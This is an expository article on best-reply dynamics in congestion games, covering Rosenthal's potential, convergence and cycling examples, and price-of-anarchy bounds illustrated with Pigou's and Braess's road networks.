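# Best-reply dynamics in congestion games: when they converge, and how costly the equilibria they reach are

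## What is a congestion game, and what is best-reply dynamics?

A congestion game is a model of users who choose among shared resources, where the cost of each resource depends on how many of them use it. The standard example is drivers choosing roads, but the model also covers data packets on network links, computing jobs on machines, and most other situations in which people or programs get in each other's way because there are many of them. Best-reply dynamics is a simple account of how these users adjust. A user who could do better switches to the lowest-cost option given what everyone else is doing, then another user does the same, and so on until nobody can do better by switching.

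The ideas behind congestion games are older than the name. In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou described traffic dividing between two roads. In 1952 the traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop stated a condition for a settled pattern of traffic. Robert Rosenthal, an American economist, defined the general class of games in 1973 and proved that every game in it has at least one state in which no user can gain by switching alone.

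### Users, resources and costs

A congestion game has a finite set of users and a finite set of resources. Each user has a list of allowed strategies, and each strategy is a set of resources. In a road network, for example, the resources are stretches of road, and a strategy is a route, the set of stretches a driver takes between home and work. Drivers with different homes and workplaces have different lists of routes, but their routes may include the same bridge.

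The number of users on a resource is its load. Every resource *e* has a cost function c_e(k), which gives the cost that each of its users pays when the load is k. A user pays for every resource in their strategy. Write *s* for the state of the game (one chosen strategy for each user) and k_e(s) for the load on *e* in that state. The cost to user *i* is then

C_i(s) = Σ c_e(k_e(s)), summed over the resources *e* in user *i*'s strategy.

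In *Selfish Network Routing, Congestion Games, and the Price of Anarchy*, Etessami takes this definition from Rosenthal. The social cost is the sum of all users' costs. It is often easier to calculate road by road. A road e with load k adds k · c_e(k), because each of its k drivers incurs a cost of c_e(k).

Suppose a bridge takes 2k minutes to cross when k drivers use it, and the high street beyond it takes 5 minutes however busy it is. Three drivers cross the bridge, and one of them continues along the high street. That driver spends 6 + 5 = 11 minutes in total, and the bridge adds 3 × 6 = 18 minutes to the social cost.

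In a congestion game, the cost of using a resource may depend only on *how many* users it has, so a road game where a lorry slows traffic as much as four cars do doesn't qualify. Roth's *When do Best Response Dynamics Converge?* (2017) starts from a game that has players and facilities but whose costs put it just outside the definition, and shows that best-reply (or "best-response") dynamics still converges. Users of the same resource must also have the same cost. Milchtaich (1996) relaxed that condition in games where each player picks a single option, and let crowding hurt each player differently. These games still have an equilibrium, but players who switch to best replies one at a time can end up in a cycle.

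The definition does not require cost to rise with load. Users who split a fixed bill each pay less when more of them join, and they are also playing a congestion game, despite the name.

### Best replies and equilibria

In an example without roads, there are six equal computing jobs and two machines, one fast and one slow. Each job's owner picks one machine, so a strategy here is a single resource. Each machine works on its jobs in short turns, so its jobs all finish at about the same time. If a machine has k jobs, they finish after k minutes on the fast machine or 2k minutes on the slow one.

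A best reply is the choice that minimizes one user's cost while everyone else's choice stays fixed. That cost includes the delay the user's own job adds, so if three jobs are already on the fast machine, the owner of a fourth should expect to wait 4 minutes there, not 3.

An equilibrium is a state in which no user can lower their own cost by switching alone. If four jobs are on the fast machine and two are on the slow one, every job takes 4 minutes. An owner who moved a job from slow to fast would wait 5 minutes, and one who moved a job from fast to slow would wait 6, so this is an equilibrium. It is also strict, meaning that every user's cost would rise if they switched alone. When an equilibrium is not strict, at least one user is indifferent between staying and switching, and that user's choice can matter a good deal.

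The social cost of this state is 24 minutes, and no other division of the jobs does better (three and three gives 27, as does five and one), so selfish choice does not raise the social cost here.

### The procedure and its gaps

Best-reply dynamics runs as follows:

1. Check whether any user could lower their own cost by switching alone. If nobody could, stop.
2. Otherwise, let one such user switch to a best reply.
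3. Go back to step 1.

All six jobs start on the slow machine, where each takes 12 minutes. The first owner to switch to the fast machine waits 1 minute, the second 2, the third 3 and the fourth 4. Play stops after these four moves, because the two jobs left on the slow machine now take 4 minutes each, while a fifth job on the fast machine would take 5.

If the procedure stops, it stops at an equilibrium, since the test for stopping is the definition of an equilibrium. In a congestion game it must stop, because there is a potential, a single function of the state that falls with each move by exactly as much as the mover's cost. As Etessami presents Rosenthal's theorem, this holds for any sequence of moves in which each mover ends up strictly better off, even if they don't choose the option with the lowest cost.

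A modeller has to specify several details before the procedure predicts anything definite, including who moves next. In the machine example, the first four owners to move get the fast machine, so there are 15 possible end states, one for each pair of jobs left behind. These all have the same loads and costs, so the order of moves makes no difference to either, but in other games it can. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, found that the order of moves is essentially irrelevant to whether play converges in games with a potential, but matters enormously across all possible games. Their result for potential games does not cover which end state play reaches.

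Ties also need a rule. Two options may be equally good for the user about to move, or the user may be indifferent between moving and staying. In the procedure above, an indifferent user stays put, but other conventions are possible. The starting state is also unspecified. Morning traffic might start from yesterday's pattern, or from whatever drivers did on the day a new road opened.

Best-reply dynamics also assumes that users know enough to find their best reply. A driver needs to know what the travel time would be on roads they did not take if their own car were added, but someone who drives the same route every day mostly learns about that route.

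### Many drivers or a continuum

The games so far are atomic, meaning that they have finitely many users, each large enough to affect costs. When one job joins a machine, for example, the cost changes for every job on it. A non-atomic game has a continuum of users, each too small to affect any cost, and the load on a road is the share or amount of traffic on it. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) uses this version for most of its analysis, with a car on a highway or a packet in a communication network as the negligible user. This version is convenient because it lets us use calculus and removes the "plus one" from best replies.

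In a non-atomic game, equilibrium takes the form of Wardrop's condition: between any given start and destination, all the routes that drivers use take the same time, and no unused route is faster. Wardrop's original version, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, was slightly stronger, requiring every unused route to be strictly slower. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the weaker form is equivalent to equilibrium, and the difference matters in the example below.

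Atomic and non-atomic games are closely related. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) cites a proof that the equilibrium of a network game with finitely many players approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows. Treating players as a continuum is usually a fair approximation for a city's traffic but a poor one for six jobs on two machines.

Wardrop also proposed an alternative to equal travel times, in which traffic divides so that the average journey time is as short as possible. A planner would want this division, which minimises the social cost. In Wardrop's made-up example with three routes, it was only slightly better than the division with equal travel times. The gap is larger in Pigou's example with two roads.

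### Pigou's two roads

A thousand drivers want to get from one town to another, and each can take one of two roads. The wide road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x/1000 hours when x drivers use it, so it is very quick when nearly empty and takes an hour when everybody uses it.

If x drivers take the narrow road, the social cost is x · x/1000 + (1000 − x) hours, which is smallest at x = 500. The 500 drivers on the narrow road then spend half an hour each, or 250 hours together, and the 500 on the wide road spend an hour each, or 500 hours together. The total is 750 hours.

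An even split will not last, because a driver on the wide road has a cost of 1 and could reduce it to 0.501 by switching. The next driver also gains by switching, and so does the one after that. When all 1,000 drivers are on the narrow road, each has a cost of 1 and nobody can do better on the wide road. The social cost is then 1,000, a third more than the optimum.

Drivers consider their own travel time and ignore the delay they cause others. The first driver to leave the even split saves 0.499 but adds 0.001 to the journey of each of the 500 drivers already on the narrow road. That adds up to 0.5, so the switch raises the total travel time by 0.001. Later switches raise the total by much more. The driver who takes the load from 998 to 999 saves 0.001 but adds 0.998 to the other drivers' combined travel time.

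The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. For Pigou's roads it is 1000/750, or 4/3. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a ratio of this kind to measure the loss caused by a lack of regulation. Roughgarden and Tardos, who credit Papadimitriou with the name, proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any non-atomic network whose costs are linear in load.

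The price of stability is the social cost of the *best* equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. It matters to a planner who can suggest an equilibrium but cannot force anyone to stay in a non-equilibrium state.

With exactly 1,000 drivers, the price of stability is slightly lower than the price of anarchy, because everyone taking the narrow road is not the only equilibrium. Suppose one driver stays on the wide road. That driver's cost is 1 and would still be 1 after switching, while the other 999 drivers each have a cost of 0.999, which would rise if they switched. The social cost is 999.001, so the price of stability is about 1.332 instead of 1.333. Best-reply dynamics starting from the even split reaches such an equilibrium after 499 moves. Neither kind of equilibrium is strict, because in each at least one driver could switch without raising their own cost.

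In the non-atomic version, the only equilibrium puts all traffic on the narrow road, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 4/3. The unused wide road costs as much as the narrow one, so the example satisfies the modern form of Wardrop's condition but not his original wording. Roughgarden and Tardos cite a result from the 1950s that all equilibria of a non-atomic network have the same social cost, provided that costs are continuous and never fall as load rises. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are therefore equal in all such networks.

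In atomic games, the price of stability and the price of anarchy can differ greatly. Suppose ten firms each need one of two data links, which rent for 10 and 90, and the firms on a link split its rent equally. If all ten are on the cheap link, each pays 1 and none wants to leave. If all ten are on the expensive link, each pays 9, and a firm that moved alone to the cheap link would pay its full rent of 10, so this is also a strict equilibrium. There are no other equilibria. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 9, and which one applies depends on which equilibrium the firms reach.

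The numbers in the road example were added later. Pigou's 1920 passage, reprinted in McDonald (2013), *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, is about carts and has no figures. Pigou observed that traffic left to itself would make the two roads equally troublesome, and that moving a few carts from one to the other could sometimes greatly ease the first while barely slowing the second. He recommended a well-chosen tax, and for this he has come to be seen as the father of road pricing. McDonald argues that Pigou was instead using the roads to support a general claim about industries with diminishing returns. The economist Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the roads did not support that claim, and Pigou dropped them from the second edition of his book. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s.

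### Why the process matters

An equilibrium is a state that nobody wants to leave, but its definition doesn't specify how players reach it. Drivers in Pigou's example suffer the 4/3 loss only if they crowd onto the narrow road, so the figure would be of little interest if no believable process led them there.

Early writers on traffic mostly assumed that drivers would reach an equilibrium. Wardrop thought equal travel times "quite a likely" outcome because one might assume that traffic would settle into a pattern where no driver could gain by changing routes. Correa and Stier-Moses likewise describe the equilibrium as the steady state travellers reach after a period of adjusting their routes. This assumption is fairly persuasive for commuters, who face nearly the same problem every weekday and have time to experiment, but much less so for holiday traffic or the first week after a bridge closes.

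Explaining how users reach an equilibrium, rather than assuming that they do, requires a model of how they behave when they are not at one. *Best-Response Dynamics* (2016), a chapter of Tim Roughgarden's textbook on algorithmic game theory, makes this point and adds that, since no simple rule describes real behaviour exactly, the conclusions worth trusting are those that hold under several different natural rules.

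Not every congestion game meets that standard. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, studied the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and each wants to be on the less crowded side. They compared several well-known learning processes and got considerably different predictions. Part of the difficulty is that players can be indifferent between the two sides. When five players have split three against two, a player who leaves the larger side makes the other side a group of three and is exactly as crowded as before. Play stops there if indifferent players must stay where they are, but if they may move, players in the majority can keep changing sides forever.

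## Why does switching one user at a time come to rest?

A switch in best-reply dynamics helps the user who makes it but can hurt several others, who may then switch too. In a congestion game, this cannot go on forever, because each switch lowers Rosenthal's potential by as much as it lowers the mover's cost.

### Rosenthal's potential

To calculate the potential of a state *s*, take each road *e* and add up its costs at every load from 1 to its current load k_e(s). Then add the totals for all the roads:

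Φ(s) = Σ_e Σ_{k=1..k_e(s)} c_e(k).

We can imagine that the network starts empty and users arrive one at a time. As each user arrives, we record the cost of their roads at the current loads, including their own, and we don't change this record when others arrive later. Φ is the sum of the recorded costs. The order of arrival doesn't affect Φ, since three users of a road, for example, always add c_e(1) + c_e(2) + c_e(3) in total. We can therefore treat any user as the last to arrive. The last user's recorded cost is exactly their current cost in the game, so Φ equals that cost plus an amount that depends only on the other users.

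We can also check this road by road. Suppose user *i* switches from strategy S to strategy T and no one else does, which takes the game from state s to state s′.

- A road in both S and T keeps its load. Its part of Φ stays the same, and so does what *i* pays there.
- A road in neither S nor T also keeps its load, and *i* pays nothing there before or after.
- A road in S but not in T loses one user. Its part of Φ loses the last term, c_e(k_e(s)), which is exactly what *i* was paying there.
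- A road in T but not in S gains one user. Its part of Φ gains the term c_e(k_e(s) + 1), which is exactly what *i* now pays there.

Adding these up gives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = Σ_{e in T only} c_e(k_e(s) + 1) − Σ_{e in S only} c_e(k_e(s)) = C_i(s′) − C_i(s).

So if a switch saves the mover 4 minutes, Φ falls by 4. If users move only when they strictly gain, Φ falls with every move and play can never return to an earlier state. There are finitely many states, so play must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. (The number of states can be enormous, so this says little about how long play takes.)

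Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, made this comparison for road networks and noted that it works even if costs are negative or fall with load. His theorem was that an equilibrium exists. A state that minimises Φ must be an equilibrium, because a profitable switch would lower Φ further.

Five drivers and two roads make a small example. Each road costs its load, and all five drivers start on road A.

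| Drivers on A and B | Cost on A | Cost on B | Φ | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 5 | – | 1+2+3+4+5 = 15 | 25 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 1 | (1+2+3+4) + 1 = 11 | 17 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 | 2 | (1+2+3) + (1+2) = 9 | 13 |

The first driver to leave A saves 4 and the second saves 2, and Φ falls by the same amounts. A third driver's cost would be 3 on either road, so play stops after two moves. The social cost also falls here, but in Pigou's example it rises while Φ falls.

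Play does not always stop at the lowest possible Φ. In an example of Rosenthal's, two drivers leave the same town, one for B and one for C. Each can start on road 1 or road 2, and each road's cost to a driver is the square of its load. The onward roads cost nothing, except that the one from road 2 to C costs 1. If the driver bound for C takes road 1 and the other takes road 2, each has a cost of 1 and Φ is 2. If they trade roads, the driver bound for C has a cost of 2, the other has a cost of 1, and Φ is 3. Neither driver will then switch alone, because sharing a road would raise the switching driver's cost to 4. Both would have to switch at once to lower Φ, but best-reply dynamics moves only one driver at a time.

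### Potential games

In *Potential Games* (1996), Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a potential game as any game that has a potential, whether or not it involves roads. They also named the property that matters for dynamics, the finite improvement property. A game has this property if every sequence of strictly improving moves, made by one player at a time, ends.

An exact potential guarantees the finite improvement property, but so does any weaker function that falls with every improving move. Every finite game with the property has such a function. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) describes a simple one, based on scoring each state by the number of other states from which improving moves can lead to it. An improving move from s to s′ raises the score, because every state that leads to s also leads to s′, and so does s itself. The negative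 of the score therefore falls with every improving move.

Exact potentials are rarer. Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game, so the two classes are the same. This holds because each player's cost in such a game is the sum of the potential, which is the same for everyone, and a remainder that depends only on what the other players do. We can construct resources that reproduce both parts. For the potential, we create one resource for each state t and include it in a player's strategy whenever that strategy is the player's choice in t. All n players then use this resource only when the game is in state t. We set its cost to Φ(t) when n players use it and zero at lower loads, so it adds Φ(t) to every player's cost in state t and nothing in other states. A similar construction reproduces the remainders.

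These resources are formal devices that don't resemble roads, and the construction needs one for every state of the game. Ten players with two choices each have 1,024 states. Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, points out that because of this growth the construction doesn't extend to a continuum of players, and that the equivalence fails there.

### A continuum of drivers

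The potential for non-atomic games is older than Rosenthal's. It comes from Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, and replaces the sum over users with an integral over traffic:

Φ(x) = Σ_e ∫ c_e(z) dz, with each integral running from 0 to x_e, the amount of traffic on road *e*.

Moving a small amount of traffic δ from route P to route Q changes Φ by about δ times the cost of Q minus the cost of P. At a minimum of Φ, no such move can lower Φ, so no route in use costs more than an alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. In *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (2004), Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney credit the book with the first rigorous formulation of that condition. The book got eight favourable reviews, but none recognised the importance of this result.

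In Pigou's example, the travel time on the narrow road is x, the share of drivers using it, and the travel time on the wide road is always 1. Then Φ = x²/2 + (1 − x), and its slope is x − 1. The slope is negative whenever x is less than 1, so Φ keeps falling as drivers switch to the narrow road, until everyone is on it.

When costs never fall as load rises, Φ is convex, because the slope of each road's integral is that road's cost. Sandholm shows that equilibria are exactly the states that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum of Φ. For a convex function, those conditions guarantee a global minimum, so every equilibrium minimises Φ.

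This also explains why these equilibria all have the same social cost. Take two equilibria, x and y. Φ is convex and has the same minimum value at both, so it is constant along the straight line between them. Each road's integral is also convex, and convex functions can sum to a constant only if each is linear along that line. Each road's cost must therefore be the same at every load between x_e and y_e. Since every road costs the same in both equilibria, so does the cheapest route for each journey. All traffic is on cheapest routes, so the social cost is the same. By contrast, in Rosenthal's atomic example with two drivers, the two equilibria have social costs of 2 and 3, although no road's cost falls with load.

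Rosenthal also gave an example in which the continuous version gives loads far from the actual ones. Six drivers leave one place for six different destinations. Each has a direct route that costs 40 times the square of its traffic, and an alternative through a shared road that costs 7 plus the road's load. In the continuous version, half of each driver's traffic goes each way, both routes cost 10, and the shared road has a load of 3. When each driver must choose a single route, a direct trip costs 40, so all six take the shared road, which then has a load of 6, at a cost of 13 each.

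With a continuum of drivers, adjustment can be described as a continuous flow of traffic between routes. Sandholm proves that such flows converge under two main conditions. Positive correlation means that traffic shifts, on the whole, from higher-cost routes to lower-cost ones. Noncomplacency means that the flow stops only at an equilibrium. Positive correlation makes the potential fall whenever traffic is shifting, so the flow cannot cycle, and with noncomplacency added, it approaches equilibrium from every starting state. Both conditions hold, for example, when drivers switch only to routes with below-average cost, and more often to those further below the average.

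The theorem does not cover some familiar processes. In one standard model, the replicator dynamics, a route that nobody uses never regains traffic, as if drivers only copied each other. If all of Pigou's drivers start on the wide road, they stay there, even though the narrow road is empty. Continuous-time best-reply dynamics is excluded because the theorem requires the flow to vary smoothly with the state, and best replies jump when two routes tie. The process still satisfies positive correlation, so its exclusion is not a sign of cycling.

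If costs *fall* with load, a non-atomic game can have equilibria that no sensible process would reach. Suppose people choose between two services, each of which gets cheaper as more people use it. An even split is an equilibrium, because one person in a continuum is too small to change either cost. But it is a maximum of Φ, and after the slightest imbalance everyone moves towards the more popular service. Sandholm shows that the stable equilibria are the local minima of Φ (maxima in his version, which uses payoffs instead of costs).

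### When crowding hurts users differently

Rosenthal's argument holds only if all users of a resource face the same cost. If their costs differ, best replies can cycle even when each user picks a single resource, as in an example Milchtaich constructed with three users and three resources.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each choose between car parks X, Y and Z. Ana prefers Z, then Y; Ben prefers X, then Z; and Cleo prefers Y, then X. Each finds the remaining car park too far away to consider. Being alone in a favourite costs 1, being alone in a second choice costs 2, sharing a second choice with one other person costs 3, and sharing a favourite costs 4. These numbers satisfy Milchtaich's conditions. At the start, Ana is in Y, and Ben and Cleo share X.

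| Mover | Switch | Mover's cost | Where Ana, Ben and Cleo now are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y to Z | 2 to 1 | Z, X, X |
| Ben | X to Z | 4 to 3 | Z, Z, X |
| Cleo | X to Y | 2 to 1 | Z, Z, Y |
| Ana | Z to Y | 4 to 3 | Y, Z, Y |
| Ben | Z to X | 2 to 1 | Y, X, Y |
| Cleo | Y to X | 4 to 3 | Y, X, X |

After six moves, each a best reply, everyone is back where they started, so no potential could fall at every step. Rosenthal's sum fails because the order of arrival now matters. The costs at Z add up to 4 if Ana arrives before Ben (1 for her and 3 for him), but to 6 if Ben arrives first (2 for him and 4 for her).

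The game does have two equilibria, one where all three are alone in their favourites and one where all three are alone in their second choices. The cycle continues only if the three move in a particular order. In each of its six states two people want to move, and if the one who would continue the cycle doesn't go first, the other's move leads immediately to an equilibrium. At the start, for example, Ben could move to the empty Z, which would leave everyone with their second choice. If a coin toss decides who moves each time, play lasts two moves on average and has a 1 in 64 chance of completing a full lap.

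Milchtaich proved that chance has this effect in all games of this type. With n users and r resources, some sequence of at most r·n(n + 1)/2 best replies leads from any state to an equilibrium. If every user who wants to move always has at least some fixed positive chance of going next, then play has at least a fixed positive chance of following such a sequence from any state. It therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability one.

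This result leaves open how long play might take to stop. Ackermann and Röglin (2018), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion Games*, studied games in which each user has only two options. Ana, Ben and Cleo form the smallest ring, in which each user shares one option with each neighbour. In larger rings with the same kind of preferences, a random best reply is equally likely to raise or lower the number of users on their favourites by one. Play stops when that number reaches zero or n, the total number of users. If k users start on their favourites, a standard result on random walks gives an average of k(n − k) moves, or 2,500 if 50 of 100 users start on their favourites. If the options and users form a tree instead of a ring, best replies cannot cycle, whatever order users move in. For user-specific costs in general, Ackermann and Röglin conjecture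 that the expected number of moves can grow faster than any polynomial, but their evidence comes from simulations.

Milchtaich showed that improving moves always stop in a game with only two resources, however much the users' costs differ. If play did cycle, some user's move would bring resource 2 to its highest load in the cycle. That user would prefer resource 2 at its most crowded to resource 1 at its least crowded, and so would never move back. But every user who moves during a cycle has to move back, so play cannot cycle.

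Personal constants don't stop the switching from coming to rest either. One driver may dislike a tunnel and another may have to pay a toll, but if crowding adds the same delay for both, we can add everyone's personal constants to Rosenthal's sum and the proof still works. *Congestion games with player specific constants* proves a more general version for parallel links. The trouble in the car park example is that crowding adds 3 to Ana's cost in Z but only 1 to Ben's.

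Ackermann and Röglin cite Milchtaich's finding that when users choose whole routes and have user-specific costs, the game may have no equilibrium. In that case, no order of moves can bring play to rest.

### Heavy vehicles and fleets

A lorry that slows traffic as much as four cars has a weight of 4, and the load on a road becomes the total weight of its users. Suppose one car and one lorry share a road whose cost to each user equals its load. If the car arrives first, its cost on arrival is 1 and the lorry's is 5. If the lorry arrives first, its cost on arrival is 4 and the car's is 5. The totals differ, so Rosenthal's sum no longer works. But if we multiply each of these costs by the user's weight, the total is 21 in either order, and this weighted sum can serve as a potential. Each switch changes it by the mover's weight times the mover's change in cost.

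This repair works whenever each road's cost is a constant plus a multiple of its load, but it fails for many other costs. For example, if the road's cost is the square of its load, the weighted total is 101 when the car comes first and 89 when the lorry comes first. On some networks with nonlinear costs, weighted users have no equilibrium.

Switching still comes to rest when users have different weights, provided each user picks a single road, all users have the same cost functions, and costs never fall with load. Milchtaich's argument for users of equal weight carries over. Suppose play cycled, and take the highest cost reached by any road whose load changes during the cycle. Some user must have joined that road as it reached its highest load. They joined because the road they left cost even more. But the load on that road changed too, which contradicts the choice of the highest cost, so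 play cannot cycle.

Weights combined with user-specific costs can remove equilibrium. Milchtaich gives an example with users of weight 1, 2 and 3 arranged in a circle. Each has two worthwhile options, left and right, and each one's best reply is always the opposite of the previous user's choice. Three users in a circle cannot all choose the opposite of the previous user, so someone always wants to move. When weights differ, even personal constants can keep best replies from settling. *Congestion games with player specific constants* includes a weighted game on three parallel links in which three users can go on making best replies forever.

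Switching can go on indefinitely when a company controls several vehicles, because the company cares about the delays its vehicles cause each other. In Rosenthal's example, a driver wants to go from A to B, and a dispatcher has two taxis to send from A to C. Road 1 leads to B and has a delay of 3 plus twice the number of vehicles on it. Road 2 leads to C and has a delay of 0, 6 or 7 with one, two or three vehicles on it. A link from C to B adds no delay, and a link from B to C adds four times the number of vehicles on it. If the driver takes road 1, the dispatcher sends one taxi each way, because the taxis' total delay is then 11, compared with 12 if both take road 2. The driver then switches to road 2, which reduces his delay from 7 to 6. The dispatcher responds by sending both taxis along road 2, which reduces their total delay from 15 to 14. The driver's delay is now 7, so he returns to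 road 1, where it is 5, and the cycle repeats. Sending both taxis along road 1 is never worthwhile, so the game has no equilibrium.

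## Can moves that help each user leave all of them worse off?

Moves that help each user can leave all of them worse off. Rosenthal's potential, Φ, guarantees that switching stops, but not that anyone ends up better off. Each move lowers Φ by only the mover's saving, and the move can add more delay for everyone else than it saves the mover. In some networks this happens at every step, until even the users who moved are worse off than at the start.

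### Braess's network

Dietrich Braess published the standard example in 1968. In a version with four drivers, everyone travels from S to T, either through A or through B. The roads from S to A and from B to T are narrow, and take 10 minutes for each driver using them. The roads from A to T and from S to B are wide, and take 45 minutes however busy they are. When two drivers take each route, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. No driver gains by switching, because a third driver on a narrow road would need 30 + 45 = 75 minutes.

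Then a link opens from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can now go from S to A to B to T, using both narrow roads and neither wide one.

| Driver who moves to the link | Mover's cost | Delay added to others | Φ | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | – | 240 | 260 |
| First driver from the A side | 65 to 50 | 20 | 225 | 265 |
| First driver from the B side | 75 to 60 | 20 | 210 | 270 |
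| Second driver from the A side | 75 to 70 | 30 | 205 | 295 |
| Second driver from the B side | 85 to 80 | 30 | 200 | 320 |

The first mover saves 15 minutes but becomes the third driver on the road from B to T, which adds 10 minutes to the trips of the two drivers already there. The social cost rises by 5 minutes. The later movers also gain from their own moves, but they recover only some of the time they lost when others moved. The last driver's trip takes 65 minutes at the start, rises to 85 as the others move, and falls to 80 when that driver switches. Everyone ends at 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened.

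A different order of moves would not help. Even with all four drivers on it, the narrow road from B to T takes 40 minutes, so a driver at A always saves time by crossing the link instead of taking the wide road. The same comparison holds at S. The route over the link is therefore the fastest for every driver whatever the others do, and each driver switches to it once and stays. The end state is the only equilibrium, and it is strict, since a driver who left the link would need 85 minutes. The lowest possible social cost is still 260, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 320/260, or about 1.23.

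The loss depends on the number of drivers. With one or two, everyone takes the link, which is optimal. Total travel time at equilibrium exceeds the optimum by 6% with three drivers, 23% with four, 15% with five, 11% with six and 4% with seven. With eight or more, the narrow roads are so busy that nobody uses the link, and the equilibrium is optimal again. *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for non-atomic networks of any shape. If the cost functions are polynomials, the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. The paper also gives an example with three parallel roads and smooth convex cost functions where the ratio stays clearly above 1 at every volume of traffic, so the result needs some restriction on costs.

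With a continuum of drivers, the loss in Braess's network can be as large as in Pigou's example. In the version Hoefer gives in *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*, adding the link raises the social cost from 1.5 to 2, a ratio of 4/3.

### How far the social cost can rise

There is a limit to this kind of damage when costs are affine, meaning that each road costs ax + b at load x, with neither a nor b negative. A road with load k then adds ak² + bk to the social cost C, and ak(k + 1)/2 + bk to the potential. Twice the second amount minus the first is k(a + b), which is the load times the cost to a driver who has the road to themselves. Adding up over all roads gives

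Φ = (C + F)/2,

where F is what the same drivers would pay in total, on their current routes, if every road were otherwise empty.

So best replies lower the average of the two totals, F and C, but they can raise C if F falls by more, as happens in Braess's network. On empty roads, the route over the link would take only 20 minutes and the old routes 55, so F falls from 220 to 80 as the drivers switch. C rises from 260 to 320, and the average falls from 240 to 200.

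F is never negative and never more than C, because costs don't fall with load. It follows that

C/2 ≤ Φ ≤ C.

If best replies start from a state with social cost C₀, the social cost never exceeds 2C₀, whatever the order of moves. This is because the potential is at most C₀ at the start and never rises, and the social cost is never more than twice the potential. Play that starts at the optimum therefore ends at an equilibrium that has at most twice the optimal social cost, so the price of stability is at most 2. The guarantee is much less useful if play starts from a bad state, since it compares the outcome only with the starting state.

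The exact limit on the price of stability is lower, at 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577. The proof compares the optimum *s*\* with the lowest-potential state *s*, which must be an equilibrium, so Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s\*). No user can gain by switching alone to their strategy in *s*\*, so C(s) is at most the sum of the costs each user would have after making that switch alone. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, combine two inequalities of this kind. Adding the first inequality to 1/√3 times the second gives C(s) ≤ 1.577 · C(s\*).

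Even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum, as an example with two drivers shows. The first driver must take a road whose delay equals the number of drivers on it. The second can share that road or take a private one with a delay of 2.01. If they use separate roads, their total delay is 1 + 2.01 = 3.01. But the second driver saves 0.01 by sharing, and then each has a delay of 2, for a total of 4. This is the only equilibrium, and its total delay is about 1.33 times the optimum. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, describe the worst cases as considerably more complicated. These cases need many users, and the ratio reaches 1.577 only in the limit. In the version that Kleer and Schäfer use, there are about 37 users with no choice for every 100 who have one.

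The figure of 1.577 applies to the best equilibrium, but best replies that start at the optimum may stop at another one with a higher potential. For that equilibrium, the limit proven here is still 2.

### The worst equilibrium

Play from an arbitrary state may stop at any equilibrium, so the worst one matters too. In atomic games with affine costs, the worst equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times the optimum. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved this in 2005, as did Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently. The bound is exact because a game with three users attains it.

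Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives the proof in a general form that he calls a smoothness argument. Take any two states *s* and *s*\*. Let each user in turn switch alone from their strategy in *s* to their strategy in *s*\*, while everyone else stays as in *s*, and write C_i(s\*_i, s_−i) for what user *i* would then pay. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two states,

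Σ_i C_i(s\*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s).

Now let *s* be an equilibrium and *s*\* the optimum. No user gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the left side, and therefore at most λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s). If μ is below 1, we can rearrange this to get

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*).

It remains to find λ and μ for affine costs. Suppose a road has load z in state *s* and load y in state *s*\*. A user who switches alone to this road finds at most z + 1 users there, including themselves, and y users have it in their *s*\* strategy. The road therefore adds at most y(a(z + 1) + b) to the left side. For whole numbers y and z,

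y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

If we multiply by 3 and move everything to one side, we need to show that 5y² + z² − 3yz − 3y ≥ 0.

- If y = 0, it equals z².
- If y = 1, it equals (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers.
- If y is 2 or more, we can write it as (z − 3y/2)² + y(11y − 12)/4, and both parts are at least zero.

Including the constant b preserves the inequality as long as b isn't negative, because then by is at most (5/3)by + (1/3)bz. So the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and the ratio is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

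In Braess's network, a driver who left the link for their old route would face a cost of 85, so the left side is 340. The right side is (5/3) · 260 + (1/3) · 320 = 540. The social cost of 320 is below both, partly because all four drivers have the same start and destination. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a smaller limit for *n* users who all have the same options, (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), which is 2 for four drivers. If users have different weights, the limit for affine costs rises from 2.5 to about 2.618.

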